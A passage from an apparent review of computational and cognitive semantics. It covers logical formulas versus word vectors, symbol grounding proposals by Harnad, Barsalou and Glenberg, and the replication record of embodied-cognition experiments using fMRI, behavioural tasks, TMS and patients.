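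The mistakes that remain are often hard to notice. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads the database's error messages and corrects its query. With Claude Opus 4.6, this fixed every failed query except those that timed out and one that referenced a nonexistent column. It did not help when the model confused two columns with similar names, because such a query runs normally and returns the wrong data.

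Models also translate sentences into logic to check arguments. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) has a model build the formula piece by piece, which improved accuracy by 31% on average over a method that only forces the output to be well formed. The system still went into an endless loop on "John is unable to walk", where the negation is part of the word "unable".

### What formulas capture that word similarity does not

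"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average word vector but different logical forms, bit(dog, man) and bit(man, dog).

Negation causes similar trouble for word similarity. One of the questions about job adverts asks for jobs that use Java and are not with IBM. In simplified form, the formula is:

λx. job(x) ∧ language(x, java) ∧ ¬company(x, ibm)

The symbol ¬ means "not". Without it, the formula returns exactly the Java jobs that the original question excludes. Yet the two questions differ by only one very common word, so their averaged vectors would be almost identical.

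Quantifiers, such as "every", "some" and "no", affect which conclusions follow. "A father walks" entails "A man walks", but with "no" the inference runs in the opposite direction, from "No man walks" to "No father walks". The cosine between "father" and "man" is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the reversal. The logical account explains it by the fact that fathers are a subset of men. If nobody in the larger set walks, nobody in the smaller one does. This account also helps to explain why "No man ever walks" is acceptable English but "A man ever walks" is not. Roughly speaking, "ever" needs a context in which inferences run from the larger set to the smaller.

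The account also has well-known difficulties. "Woodchuck" and "groundhog" name the same species, so a theory based only on truth has trouble explaining how John can believe that Phil is a groundhog without believing that Phil is a woodchuck. The formulas also contain almost none of the information that word vectors capture well, so a program treats "state" and "province" as two different labels, with nothing to show that their meanings are similar.

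### A test with sentences that share their words

Transformers take word order into account, so the failures of averaged vectors do not show whether language models combine words as people do. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) tested this with brain imaging in *When word order matters*, an eLife paper revised in May 2026. They wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18, and the sentences in each group used mostly the same words. The first sentence in one group was "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Other sentences in the group added details, replaced a word, or swapped the roles, so that the director brought the cameraman to the equipment.

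Thirty people read each sentence, usually four times, in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar a computer model's representations were. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. Another 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

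The models included a simple average of word vectors and five transformers, whose results the researchers averaged. Another model used Abstract Meaning Representation, which turns a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom and is the closest of the four to a logical form. The last was a hybrid that sorted the words by role, such as agent, verb or location, and compared the word vectors role by role. These are the correlations for the 918 pairs of sentences from the same group, with brain activity measured in the areas that process language:

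| Model | With brain activity | With people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Meaning graphs | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

A negative correlation means that sentences the model treated as more alike tended to produce less similar brain activity. The transformers did better than the simple average but worse than both models that represent roles explicitly. They overestimated the similarity of sentences with swapped roles, apparently because the words were the same. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) also found a mismatch with human similarity judgements when they examined how four language models represent who did what to whom.

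The brain results are weaker evidence than they first appear, because all the positive correlations are tiny and people's ratings of the sentences had almost no correlation with the brain activity. A poor match to these scans therefore does not show that a model has missed the meaning. Fodor and colleagues suggest that different tasks may explain part of the mismatch between the ratings and the brain activity, since the raters compared sentences directly while the people in the scanner read them one at a time.

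When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly to rate the same pairs, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than any model in the table. The hybrid model also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. The results therefore don't show that language models cannot tell who did what. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers have information about sentence structure but do not build it into a single representation of the sentence in the way the brain does. That supports the idea that roles matter in the brain, but it is far from showing that people translate sentences into formulas.

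### Renaming a predicate

Suppose a programmer replaces borders with p17 throughout the parser and the table of facts. The English question still contains the word "border", but the dictionary entry for it is now λx. λy. p17(y, x), and the parser produces this formula:

λx. state(x) ∧ p17(x, texas)

The machine looks in the column headed p17 and again returns Oklahoma and Louisiana. Every other question also gets the same answer as before. The name "borders" helped human readers but did not affect the calculation.

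The programmer could also replace state with p3 and every place name with a code number. The four rows above could then just as well record which members of a chess club have beaten which opponents. Someone who already knew the map of the United States might recognize the subject from a much larger table, but they would be in the position of Harnad's cryptologist. Putnam defended the more general claim that structure alone does not determine what symbols refer to.

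Liang and colleagues designed the basic version of their parser, which scored 87.9%, to ignore names in this way. They gave it no hint that the word "city" goes with the predicate city, reasoning that a Turkish speaker's word for a city would look nothing like it. The version that scored 91.4% had such hints, but they came from the researchers' list of typical words, not from the predicates' names. Language models that write SQL do use column names, so calling a column p17 would probably make their translations worse. Once the query is written, though, the database runs it the same way whatever the column is called.

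In *General Semantics*, Lewis (1970) criticised theories that translate English into a notation he called "Markerese", because a person can know the translation of a sentence without knowing what would make it true. He proposed stating truth conditions, which connect the predicate *borders* to actual borders. The people who compiled a geography database have already made this connection. Montague's theory defines entailment over all possible interpretations and is not meant to explain how a predicate becomes connected to the world. Montague regarded semantics as a branch of mathematics, not psychology.

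### Connecting predicates to sensors and motors

Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes asking university students what "red" means. Someone usually answers that it is a colour, which only gives its category, yet small children can pick out red things without a definition. A dictionary entry such as λx. red(x) is no more helpful than the students' answer. A robot can do better if red names a program that examines part of a camera image and returns true or false.

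Researchers have used semantic parsers to guide robots and to identify objects in a scene. Liang describes how the parts correspond: the command replaces the question, the robot's surroundings replace the table of facts, and a sequence of actions replaces the answer. "Pick up the red block" might become:

pickup(ιx. block(x) ∧ red(x))

The symbol ι returns the one thing that fits the description. The robot applies its programs for block and red to each object its camera detects, and pickup then sends commands to the arm motors. If there are two red blocks, ι has no single result, and a well-designed robot could ask which one the speaker means.

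The robot still picks up the same block if red is renamed p17, but nobody can now reinterpret p17 as they please. An observer can hold up objects of different colours and see which ones make it return true. If an engineer connects p17 to the program that detects blue, the robot reaches for a different block, whatever the label. The robot can also make errors that do not depend on what somebody typed into a table. For example, poor light may make an orange block look red, or the block may slip out of the gripper. Physical results can reveal such errors even in robots controlled by neural networks, with no formula between the command and the movement.

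Connecting predicates to sensors still leaves some questions open. A program that returns true for red blocks in a laboratory might be detecting red surfaces, or only a pattern they produce in the camera's output under those lamps. Many predicates also have no sensor to connect to. A robot could detect that two blocks share an edge, but the border between Texas and Oklahoma is harder to detect. Part of it follows the Red River, where a camera would show water and two banks but no sign that the river is a legal border.

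## How perception and action could give words their meaning

In the robot example, an engineer wrote the program for red and decided what to call it. Children have no engineer to do this for them, so anyone who holds that words get their meaning from perception and action has to explain how a learner could build such programs from experience and attach words to them.

### Harnad's detectors

Harnad started from two abilities. Discrimination is the ability to judge whether two things are the same or different, and how different they are. Identification is the ability to give the same response, such as the name "horse", to every member of a category. People can tell two animals apart without knowing what either of them is, so the abilities need separate explanations. Harnad's 1990 proposal has four steps:

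1. The senses produce copies of what reaches them, such as the shapes that a horse casts on the retina. Comparing these copies is enough for discrimination.
2. A detector keeps only the features that separate members of a category from things the learner might confuse with them. The raw copies cannot do this, because there are too many of them and those of horses shade gradually into those of donkeys and mules.
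3. The learner attaches a name, such as "horse", to whatever sets off the detector.
4. The learner combines names to describe new categories.

Some detectors may be innate, but evolution could not have produced one for every category that people need, so Harnad expected people to learn most of them. He suggested that a neural network could learn them. It would receive sensory copies with feedback about their names, and adjust the weight of each feature until it named the copies correctly.

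After the third step, the names are still only labels that a learner produces when certain things appear. Harnad thought they begin to work as meaningful symbols when they combine into statements about what belongs to which category. Suppose someone has detectors for horses and for stripes, and hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

In principle, this person could recognise a zebra at first sight. The new word is connected to perception through the two words that define it, even though it has no detector of its own.

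The last step is harder than the example suggests. A horse in a striped blanket also fits the description, and a detector strict enough to reject donkeys might reject zebras too. The learner has to work out that a zebra is only roughly like a horse and that the stripes belong to its coat. A longer description could explain this, but the added words would need grounding too.

### How many words need direct grounding

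Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, calculated how few words a learner would have to know already in order to learn all the others from definitions. The team, which included Harnad, treated four English dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. An invented dictionary of five words shows the method:

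| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| hot | not cold |
| cold | not hot |
| light | not dark |
| dark | not light |
| fire | hot light |

No definition uses "fire", so removing it does not make any other word harder to define. Repeating this step until no more words can be removed leaves what the researchers call the kernel, which here is the other four words. A learner needs only one word from each pair, because "hot" and "cold" define each other, and so do "light" and "dark". Someone who knows "hot" and "light" can work out the rest, and so can someone who knows "cold" and "dark". A dictionary can therefore have many different smallest sets.

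In a real dictionary the circles overlap, so a smallest set is very hard to find. For the two larger dictionaries, several days of computation produced sets that are only close to the minimum.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

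Each set contains about 1.5% of the words or slightly less. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013), an earlier analysis from the same group, gave a much higher figure for the smallest sets, about half the kernel or roughly 5% of the dictionary. Both analyses found that people learn the words in the smallest sets earlier than most other words and use them more often. Harnad's proposal would predict this, but the differences in the later study are not very big, and age of learning and frequency are hard to separate because people tend to learn common words early.

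The calculation simplifies a good deal by using only the first meaning of each word, ignoring grammar and leaving out function words such as "if" and "is". But a learner who did not understand "not" could not learn the other words in the invented dictionary. Definitions are also approximate. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues define "apple" as "round red fruit", which would also fit a cherry. They think that almost certainly no one learns one small set of words from experience and every other word from definitions. They expect people to mix experience and explanation throughout life, and insist only that the first words must come from experience.

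The dictionary results show that a learner must acquire a few hundred words by some means other than definition. Perception is one such means, but the results do not show that it is necessary, because word2vec also learns from text without using definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues reject this alternative for the reason Harnad gave in 1990, and counting words in dictionaries adds no new support for that reason.

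### Barsalou's simulators

For Harnad, "zebra" is still a string of symbols, although a grounded one. In *Perceptual symbol systems*, the psychologist Barsalou (1999) proposed a theory of the mind without arbitrary symbols. Suppose the brain has an arbitrary symbol for dogs that activates memories of dogs whenever someone thinks about dogs. Barsalou argued that the symbol is redundant because the memories are enough for the person to think about dogs. This is only true if memories can do everything that symbols do, including combining into new thoughts, and Barsalou devotes much of the paper to arguing that they can.

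When someone looks at a lemon, neurons in the brain's visual areas become active. Attention selects part of this activity, such as the part that represents shape, and memory stores a record of it without the colour or position. Attending to the lemon's smell, or to the feeling of squeezing it, leaves records in other areas. Barsalou also includes records of inner states, such as hunger or the act of comparing two things. These records are patterns of neural activity that need not be conscious, so his theory allows for people who experience little or no mental imagery.

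Records from many lemons become linked in what Barsalou calls a simulator. A simulator can partly re-create the experience of a lemon when none is present, and each re-creation is a simulation. One simulation may be of a lemon on a tree, and another of half a lemon over a plate of fish. Hearing the word "lemon" activates the simulator.

People combine simulations by filling in what attention left out. The record of a ball's shape leaves out its colour, so a simulation can make the ball blue or yellow. The record of "above" consists of two empty regions, one higher than the other. For "a balloon above a cloud", a balloon fills the upper region and a cloud the lower one. A region can also hold another relation, as in "a balloon above a jet to the left of a cloud", so the number of possible scenes is unlimited. To find out whether there is a balloon above a cloud, a person looks at the sky and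 tries to match the simulation to it.

One advantage of simulations over arbitrary symbols is that people could draw some conclusions about objects by manipulating simulations of them, without a separate rule for each case. In Barsalou's example, tilting a simulated cup represents a cup that has tipped over, whereas tilting the written word "cup" implies nothing about the cup.

Barsalou does not claim that a simulation refers to whatever it resembles. A replica of the Empire State Building on a map of the United States could stand for all of New York City. If someone says "the computer on my office desk is broken", the listener's simulation of a computer resembles many computers, and the listener needs the rest of the phrase to pick out the right one.

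### Jareb and the chair

Glenberg and Robertson give action a larger role. Their indexical hypothesis relies on affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for a given body. A chair affords sitting for an adult human but not for an elephant. It also affords protection from a snarling dog, but only for someone strong enough to lift it. They use the example "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb", which a reader would understand in three steps:

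1. The reader connects "Jareb", "the chair" and "the light bulb" to actual things nearby or to perceptual symbols of the kind that Barsalou describes.
2. The reader derives affordances from these. Jareb can climb and reach, the chair can support someone who sits or stands on it, and a hand can unscrew the bulb.
3. The reader combines the affordances, guided by the grammar of the sentence. "Stood on" places Jareb on top of the chair and not under it, and "to change" gives the goal. Standing on the chair brings the bulb within reach, so the actions fit together.

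The reader does not need a stored fact that chairs can replace ladders. Which actions fit together depends on how bodies work. A person can eat while sitting, but cannot jump. Experience and custom also matter, so a museum visitor knows not to sit on a chair on display, even though it would support them.

If Jareb is a pet fish, the third step fails, and Glenberg and Robertson conclude that the sentence does not make sense. They are right if "make sense" means describing something that could happen, but a reader who finds out that Jareb is a fish laughs at the sentence because she understands it. The hypothesis is more convincing as an account of how people judge whether an action is possible than as an account of meaning in general. It also explains less about the meaning of "lemons contain citric acid", which describes no action.

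### The strong and the weak thesis

The strong thesis is that simulation is the meaning of a word. Barsalou's 1999 theory is a version of this thesis because it equates a concept with a simulator. On this theory, people understand what a chair is once they can simulate chairs, and what people do with them, about as well as others in their culture. The weak thesis is that simulation contributes to meaning alongside other knowledge, such as associations between words.

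The strong thesis implies that someone who cannot re-create any experience of lemons lacks the concept. The weak thesis implies only that she lacks part of what others know about lemons, and she may still know that they are fruit and grow on trees. Both theses are therefore compatible with activity in the brain's perceptual areas while people read, which researchers have looked for in many experiments. To support the strong thesis in particular, they would have to show that understanding fails without this activity.

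Harnad's proposal does not depend on either thesis. Someone who learns "zebra" from a description must be able to recognize horses and stripes, but need not simulate seeing anything when the word comes up later. If experiments found no simulation at all, that would seriously undermine Barsalou's theory but not Harnad's.

Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, describe a hybrid view as the most widely accepted today. In this view, people represent concepts partly through perception, action and emotion, and partly in amodal formats, which are not tied to any of the senses.

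An early objection to the strong thesis was that Barsalou's simulators themselves seem to be amodal (Mitchell and Clement, 1999). A simulator for triangles, for example, has to produce tall, flat, large and small ones, so it cannot be an image of any one of them. Barsalou cites neurons in the visual system that respond to a line regardless of its length or angle. Three of these, joined to three that respond to corners, could represent triangles in general. He counts this as perceptual because the neurons are part of the visual system, although what they represent does not look like any particular triangle. The disagreement is partly about whether "perceptual" describes where the brain stores a representation or what the representation resembles.

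### One category among many

Landauer and Dumais suggested grounding their text-based model simply by adding columns for pictures to its table of words and articles, so that the program could learn that "rabbit" goes with pictures of rabbits. Glenberg and Robertson replied that the program would first need a way to identify which pictures contained rabbits. Harnad's detectors are meant to do this, but it is not obvious how a detector comes to pick out the right category.

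A child who hears "horse" while looking at a brown mare could take the word to mean any horse, a mare, an animal, a brown thing or that particular animal's name. Harnad argues that feedback narrows the possibilities. If the child calls a brown cow a horse, someone corrects her, and her horse detector gives less weight to colour. The detector only has to separate the things she has had to tell apart so far. In a place with only horses and cows, a lack of horns might be enough, and she would call the first donkey a horse until someone corrected her. Harnad therefore treats the features the detector relies on as provisional. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues add that categories come before language, since animals also have to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, such as eating or avoiding it. Animals can get feedback without a teacher, for example by eating the wrong plant.

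This explains how speakers come to agree on the cases they meet. It does not establish whether a word applies to a case nobody has met, because two detectors can give the same result for every animal so far and different results for the next one. To address this, Harnad proposed a behavioural test of whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. But an examiner must already know what the symbols refer to in order to apply the test, and would presumably learn this from how other people use the words.

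A wax lemon can fool a detector that relies on appearance. The learner could expose the fake by also checking inside the fruit. However, if a lemon is a lemon because of its chromosomes, as Putnam suggested, then any detector based on ordinary experience can help find lemons but does not determine what counts as one.

### "Not" and "every"

Kaup, Lüdtke and Zwaan (2007) discuss how readers could represent negation at all if they understand language through simulation. A simulation of "there is no balloon above the cloud" might be a cloud in an otherwise empty sky, but so might a simulation of "there is no kite above the cloud" or "there is a cloud".

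Barsalou distinguishes a false statement from a negative one. To find that "there is a balloon above the cloud" is false, a person simulates the scene, looks at the sky and fails to match the two. To understand "there is no balloon above the cloud", the person simulates the region above the cloud and explicitly marks the simulator for balloons as not connected to it. "There is no kite above the cloud" differs because the unconnected simulator is the one for kites. Barsalou suggests that people are familiar with failed matches from infancy, when they expect food or comfort that does not come.

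This reply distinguishes the sentences, but only by adding something nobody can see, hear or touch. This addition, the noted absence, has the same function as the symbol ¬ in a logical formula. Barsalou can call it perceptual only because he counts awareness of one's own mental acts as perception.

Kaup and Zwaan (2003) tested how easily readers could recognise a colour word after a sentence that mentioned it. Half a second after the sentence, ease of recognition depended on the sentence's structure, but after one and a half seconds it depended on the situation described. This fits the idea that readers represent both the wording and the situation, and that their model of the situation includes only what is present in it. On that interpretation, the word "not" affects what people simulate without being part of the simulation, which suits the weak thesis better than the strong one. However,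 Kaup and Zwaan also discuss an explanation based on simulation alone, so the experiment does not settle which thesis is right.

"Every" is harder to explain through simulation. For "every lemon in the bowl is yellow", a reader could simulate a bowl with six yellow lemons, but the same simulation fits "six lemons are yellow" and "some lemons are yellow". Following Barsalou's treatment of negation, the reader could instead simulate searching the bowl for a lemon of another colour and not finding one. This is plausible for a bowl, but much less so for "every even number is divisible by two", where the search would never end. It also does not explain why people can conclude from "no man walks" that no father walks, without imagining any particular men.

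Such cases are less of a problem for Harnad, whose proposal keeps symbols and grounds them, because rules for combining symbols handle them easily. But his zebra example shows only how to join two categories. Learning "every" takes more than a detector, because the situations the word describes have no feature in common.

Friedrich and colleagues recently responded to such difficulties with a minimalist account. It keeps simulation and what they call metaphoric mapping, in which people use a concrete concept to represent a more abstract one, as in "feeling down". It drops simulators and most of the other mechanisms in earlier theories. Friedrich and colleagues argue that researchers committed themselves to such details before establishing the basics, and that most people who cite Barsalou's theory mean only that the brain re-activates earlier experience.

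The account avoids Mitchell and Clement's objection because it has no simulators. But Barsalou also used simulators to explain why a lemon on a tree and half a lemon over a plate of fish belong to the same concept. Friedrich and colleagues leave the question of how people abstract from individual experiences to later research, and their two mechanisms do not by themselves explain "not" or "every". They present the account as a common framework in which researchers can test competing theories, and hope this will make theories easier to disprove. The commentary *Perceiving abstract concepts* (1999) had already objected that Barsalou's more detailed theory made no clearly testable predictions about particular abstract concepts. A deliberately vague framework predicts even less, so any decisive test will depend on the more specific hypotheses that researchers add to it.

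## Whether understanding words uses the brain's perceptual and motor systems

Action verbs allow a fairly precise test of simulation. The motor cortex, which controls movement, forms a strip down each side of the brain, with the leg area at the top, the arm area below it and the face area at the bottom. If people simulate an action when they read its name, "kick", "pick" and "lick" should activate the leg, arm and face areas respectively.

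### Reading action words in a scanner

Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller (2004), in *Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex*, looked for this pattern in 14 right-handed English speakers. They chose 50 words that reminded people of leg movements, 50 of arm movements and 50 of face movements. The three sets of words were similar in length, frequency and how easy they were to picture. The participants read the words silently in an fMRI scanner and were told to keep still. In separate scans, they moved a foot, a finger or the tongue, which showed where their motor areas were.

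Leg words activated some of the same tissue as foot movements, and arm words some of the same tissue as finger movements. The area activated by face words was next to the one for tongue movements but did not overlap with it, perhaps because many face words, such as "bite" and "chew", describe jaw movements. Hauk and colleagues attribute this pattern to learning. People often encounter the word "kick" around the time someone is kicking, which strengthens the connections between the neurons for the word and those for the movement, so that the word alone later activates both.

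The statistics behind this well-known result are not very strong. An fMRI analysis tests many thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, so some will look active by chance. The researchers did not correct the main maps for this, although they only counted groups of at least 33 adjacent cubes, and the overlap with finger and foot movements did pass a corrected test. They also compared the three groups of words in brain areas they had selected because those areas responded differently to the three groups, which makes the comparison partly circular.

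Later studies support the general finding better than the neat map. *Effects of TMS on Different Stages of Motor and Non-Motor Verb Processing* describes an experiment in which sentences about actions activated the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, but not the primary motor cortex, which carries them out. *At the Mercy of Strategies* lists several studies that found activity in the primary motor cortex. In one of them, simple action verbs activated the motor area, but words like "comprehend", which contains a stem meaning "grasp", did not. According to the review *Action/Verb processing*, the areas for hand and leg verbs overlap, which the theory did not predict. *Brain correlates of action word memory revealed by fMRI* tested 17 people as they held arm and leg words in memory, and found differences between the two sets of words only further forward in the brain than earlier reading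 studies had.

The activity also depends on what people do with the words. In *Task-Dependent Recruitment of Modality-Specific and Multimodal Regions during Conceptual Processing*, words with strong links to action produced widespread activity when people judged whether words had to do with actions, much of it in areas also active during real movements. These words activated no motor areas, even at a lenient threshold, when people only decided whether a string of letters was a word. They also produced no significant activity when people judged whether words had to do with sounds. The sound result is harder to reconcile than the letter-string result with the strong thesis, on which simulation is the meaning of a word. People may be able to recognise a word without retrieving its meaning, but they need its meaning to judge whether it has to do with sounds.

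### Activity that follows understanding

Even if the motor cortex always responded to "kick", the response might come too late to be part of understanding the word. *A critical look at the embodied cognition hypothesis* (Mahon and Caramazza, 2008) argues that readers could retrieve an abstract meaning before activation spreads to the connected motor areas. Similarly, a dog that has learned to expect food after a bell salivates when it hears the bell, but it does not recognise the bell by salivating.

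Mahon and Caramazza support this with evidence about how people speak. Argiris, Budai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Neurosurgical lesions to sensorimotor cortex do not impair action verb processing* that speakers can begin to activate the sounds of a word before they have finished selecting it. Activation therefore spreads to the next stage before the previous one ends, and seeing a hammer could activate grasping movements in the same way. This makes timing a poor way to decide between the accounts. Motor areas can respond about 200 milliseconds after a word appears, but people are still identifying the word at that point, and activation that spreads quickly would produce the same early response.

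The consensus paper *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (Körner, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) describes Mahon and Caramazza as holding that simulation is neither necessary nor helpful for processing concepts. This slightly overstates their position, since they allow that sensory and motor information can enrich an abstract concept on a particular occasion. *Why Language Processing Recruits Modality Specific Brain Regions* proposes a third possibility, that the activity in sensory and motor brain regions comes from building a model of the situation a text describes rather than from understanding the individual words.

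The accounts make different predictions about some findings but not others:

| Finding | Simulation is the meaning | Simulation contributes to meaning | Activity follows understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor areas respond to action words | expected | expected | expected |
| The response disappears in some tasks that require meaning | not expected | expected | expected |
| Disturbing motor areas makes action words harder to understand | expected | expected | not expected |
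| People with damaged motor areas understand action words normally | not expected | possible | expected |

Brain imaging can produce only the first two findings, because the others require an experimenter, an injury or a disease to interfere with the motor system.

### Moving a hand while judging a sentence

Behavioural experiments test for an interaction between language and movement without measuring the brain. In 2002 Glenberg and Kaschak asked 35 people to judge whether sentences made sense. Some sentences described movement towards the reader ("Art handed you the pen") and others movement away ("You handed Art the pen"). People answered by moving a hand either towards or away from their body. Responses took about 1,766 milliseconds on average, and were 155 milliseconds faster when the two directions matched. This difference, called the action-sentence compatibility effect, became one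 of the most widely cited findings in favour of simulation.

Others had trouble reproducing the action-sentence compatibility effect. In 2015, Papesh reported that eight of nine attempts had failed. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues then ran a much larger test in 18 laboratories, reported in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021). Glenberg and Kaschak both took part. The team recruited 1,492 people and analysed data from 1,278, after excluding those who were left-handed, made too many errors or did not know English well enough.

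Participants held down a central key while they listened to a sentence, and a coloured square told them which way to move if it made sense. The researchers measured how soon they let go of the key. They had agreed in advance that an effect of less than 50 milliseconds would be negligible and that one of more than 100 would fit the earlier literature. These are the average times in milliseconds for the 903 native English speakers:

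| Direction in the sentence | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Towards | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Away | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The two matching combinations and the two mismatching ones both average 1,935 milliseconds. None of the laboratories, including the six that tested people who spoke English as a second language, found a reliable effect. Morey and colleagues conclude that the result undermines experiments of this type but has little bearing on brain imaging or quite different behavioural methods.

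Körner and colleagues, including Glenberg, still think the effect exists under narrower conditions. They cite a meta-analysis that found a small effect in the expected direction when people responded soon after the critical words (0.21 standard deviations) and a small reverse effect when they responded later (−0.14). They add that participants in almost every laboratory seem to form two clusters, one with a positive effect and one with a negative effect, which would cancel out in the average. They suggest that people timed their responses differently in a complicated task, but call this speculation. If both faster and slower responses can count as support, the theory is hard to disprove unless researchers predict the direction beforehand.

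The best recent evidence for the effect comes from invented words. Günther and colleagues taught people that a "mende" was either a head with implanted electrodes or a biomechanical foot. The participants then judged sentences such as "You scratch your mende" by moving a hand up or down. They were faster when the hand moved towards where the body part would be. The effect was small, about 0.15 standard deviations, but it appeared in two large runs of the experiment. It occurred even though the participants had learned the word entirely from a definition, much as Harnad's learner acquires "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes".

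Even a reliable effect would not show that people simulate the meaning of a whole sentence. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that the direction often depends on the last words before the response, such as "to you" or "to Andy", so people may be reacting to those words alone.

### Matching a picture to a sentence

Other experiments test whether readers simulate how objects look. In 2001 Stanfield and Zwaan had people read sentences such as "John put the pencil in the cup" or "John put the pencil in the drawer" and then decide whether a pictured object had been in the sentence. A pencil in a cup is upright and a pencil in a drawer lies flat, though neither sentence says so. People responded faster when the pictured object was in the implied orientation. A year later, Zwaan, Stanfield and Yaxley found the same effect for shape. Their sentences described, for example, an eagle in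 the sky, where its wings are spread, or in its nest, where they are folded.

The shape effect has held up well, but the orientation effect has not. When Zwaan and Pecher repeated the experiments in 2012, they found both effects, but the orientation effect was smaller. Chen and colleagues later tested the orientation effect in nearly 4,000 people in *Investigating Object Orientation Effects Across 18 Languages* and found no convincing advantage for matching pictures.

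A reliable shape effect need not involve simulation. Someone could infer that a flying eagle has spread wings and store this in an abstract form, which would also make the matching picture easier to recognise. In 2019 Ostarek and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by showing people visual noise, designed to disrupt basic visual processing, while they listened to the sentences. If listeners used their visual system to simulate the eagle, the noise should have reduced the effect, but it did not. A task that interfered with processing meaning removed the effect. This counts against simulation in the early parts of the visual system, although a second kind of noise, aimed at later visual processing, had a very small influence.

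Whether successive words refer to the same sense, such as hearing, also affects response times. People are quicker to confirm that a blender can be loud after confirming that leaves can be rustling than after confirming that cranberries can be tart. One explanation is that switching from simulated taste to simulated sound takes time. But words about sound also tend to occur together in text, so word vectors could predict some of the same difference. Körner and colleagues cite evidence that both text statistics and simulation contribute.

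Colour effects are less consistent. People pressed a button faster when its colour matched that of the object they had read about, for example a red button after "raspberry". When the experimenters added many objects with no typical colour, the effect remained for single words but disappeared for sentences. In other colour experiments, a match slowed people down. The weak thesis, that simulation contributes to meaning alongside other knowledge, is easier to reconcile with such variation than the strong one, so these experiments are less useful for testing the weak thesis.

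### Stimulating the motor cortex

In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head produces a brief electric current in the brain tissue below. A single pulse over the hand area of the motor cortex makes the hand muscles twitch, and the size of the twitch indicates how excitable that area is. Repeated pulses can temporarily disrupt the area's normal activity, so researchers can test whether this makes people worse at understanding verbs for hand actions.

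The results appear to favour simulation. Pulvermüller and colleagues (2005) tested 12 people and found that pulses over the arm area of the motor cortex sped up responses to arm words, while pulses over the leg area sped up responses to leg words. Two later studies, with 20 and 28 people, found that repeated stimulation of the hand area slowed responses to hand verbs. Solana and Santiago (2022), in *Does the involvement of motor cortex in embodied language comprehension*, collected 43 studies that used magnetic or weak electrical stimulation, and 40 of them concluded in favour of simulation.

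But the individual findings often conflict. Buccino and colleagues tested eight people and found that listening to sentences about hand actions made twitches in the hand smaller, and sentences about foot actions made twitches in the foot smaller. A preregistered replication with 21 people found larger twitches in the hand and no change in the foot. Tomasino and colleagues found that stimulation affected how people processed action verbs when they deliberately imagined the actions, but not when they read the verbs silently or judged how common they were.

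Solana and Santiago also examined the distribution of significant p-values. If an effect is real and the studies are large enough to detect it, most of these values should fall well below the usual 0.05 threshold. Many values just under the threshold suggest weak studies or selective reporting. Solana and Santiago could not establish that the literature was measuring real effects, and they estimated that the studies had less than a 30% chance of detecting one. The studies averaged only about 23 participants, and all but one lacked a preregistered plan.

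In *Worse than expected*, Solana and Santiago (2023) used a method that copes better with differences between studies. They estimated that only about 20% of the significant results would reappear if researchers repeated the experiments exactly, though this estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 3% to about 40%. They also estimated that 6 to 10 non-significant results were missing for every significant one. Because stimulation experiments are expensive, Solana and Santiago doubt that hundreds of finished studies went unpublished. They think it more likely that researchers tried several analyses and reported the ones that gave significant results.

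In *No support for a causal role of primary motor cortex*, Solana, Escámez and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid these problems with a preregistered experiment. They disturbed participants' primary motor cortex with repeated pulses, then asked them to choose between a concrete interpretation of a phrase such as "turning off the light" ("flipping a switch") and a more abstract one ("going to sleep"). If people need motor simulation to understand the concrete meaning, the pulses should have shifted their choices. They did not, and the data were more than 30 times as probable if stimulation had no effect as if it had one. Control experiments suggested that the pulses had worked and that the task could detect a change.

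This is stronger evidence than most of the 43 earlier studies provide, but it concerns only one task and one area. Some researchers think the premotor cortex matters more. *tDCS to premotor cortex changes action verb understanding* describes the idea that people reading about an action partly prepare for it, rather than re-enact past actions. If so, the simulation should occur mainly in areas that plan movements.

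### Patients with damaged motor systems

Stimulation disturbs the brain only briefly and slightly, so lasting damage should be a harder test. Earlier studies had mostly tested patients with more widespread damage, but Argiris and colleagues studied 20 people who were a week away from surgery for tumours in or beside the parts of the cortex that control movement and process bodily sensation. Almost all had noticed problems such as weakness, tingling or seizures.

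One task did require patients to imagine movement. They looked at rotated pictures of hands and decided whether each was a left or a right hand, which people usually do by imagining their own hand turning. Of the 19 patients who tried it, nine scored below the normal range. Those nine averaged 52%, hardly better than guessing, while healthy people averaged 86%.

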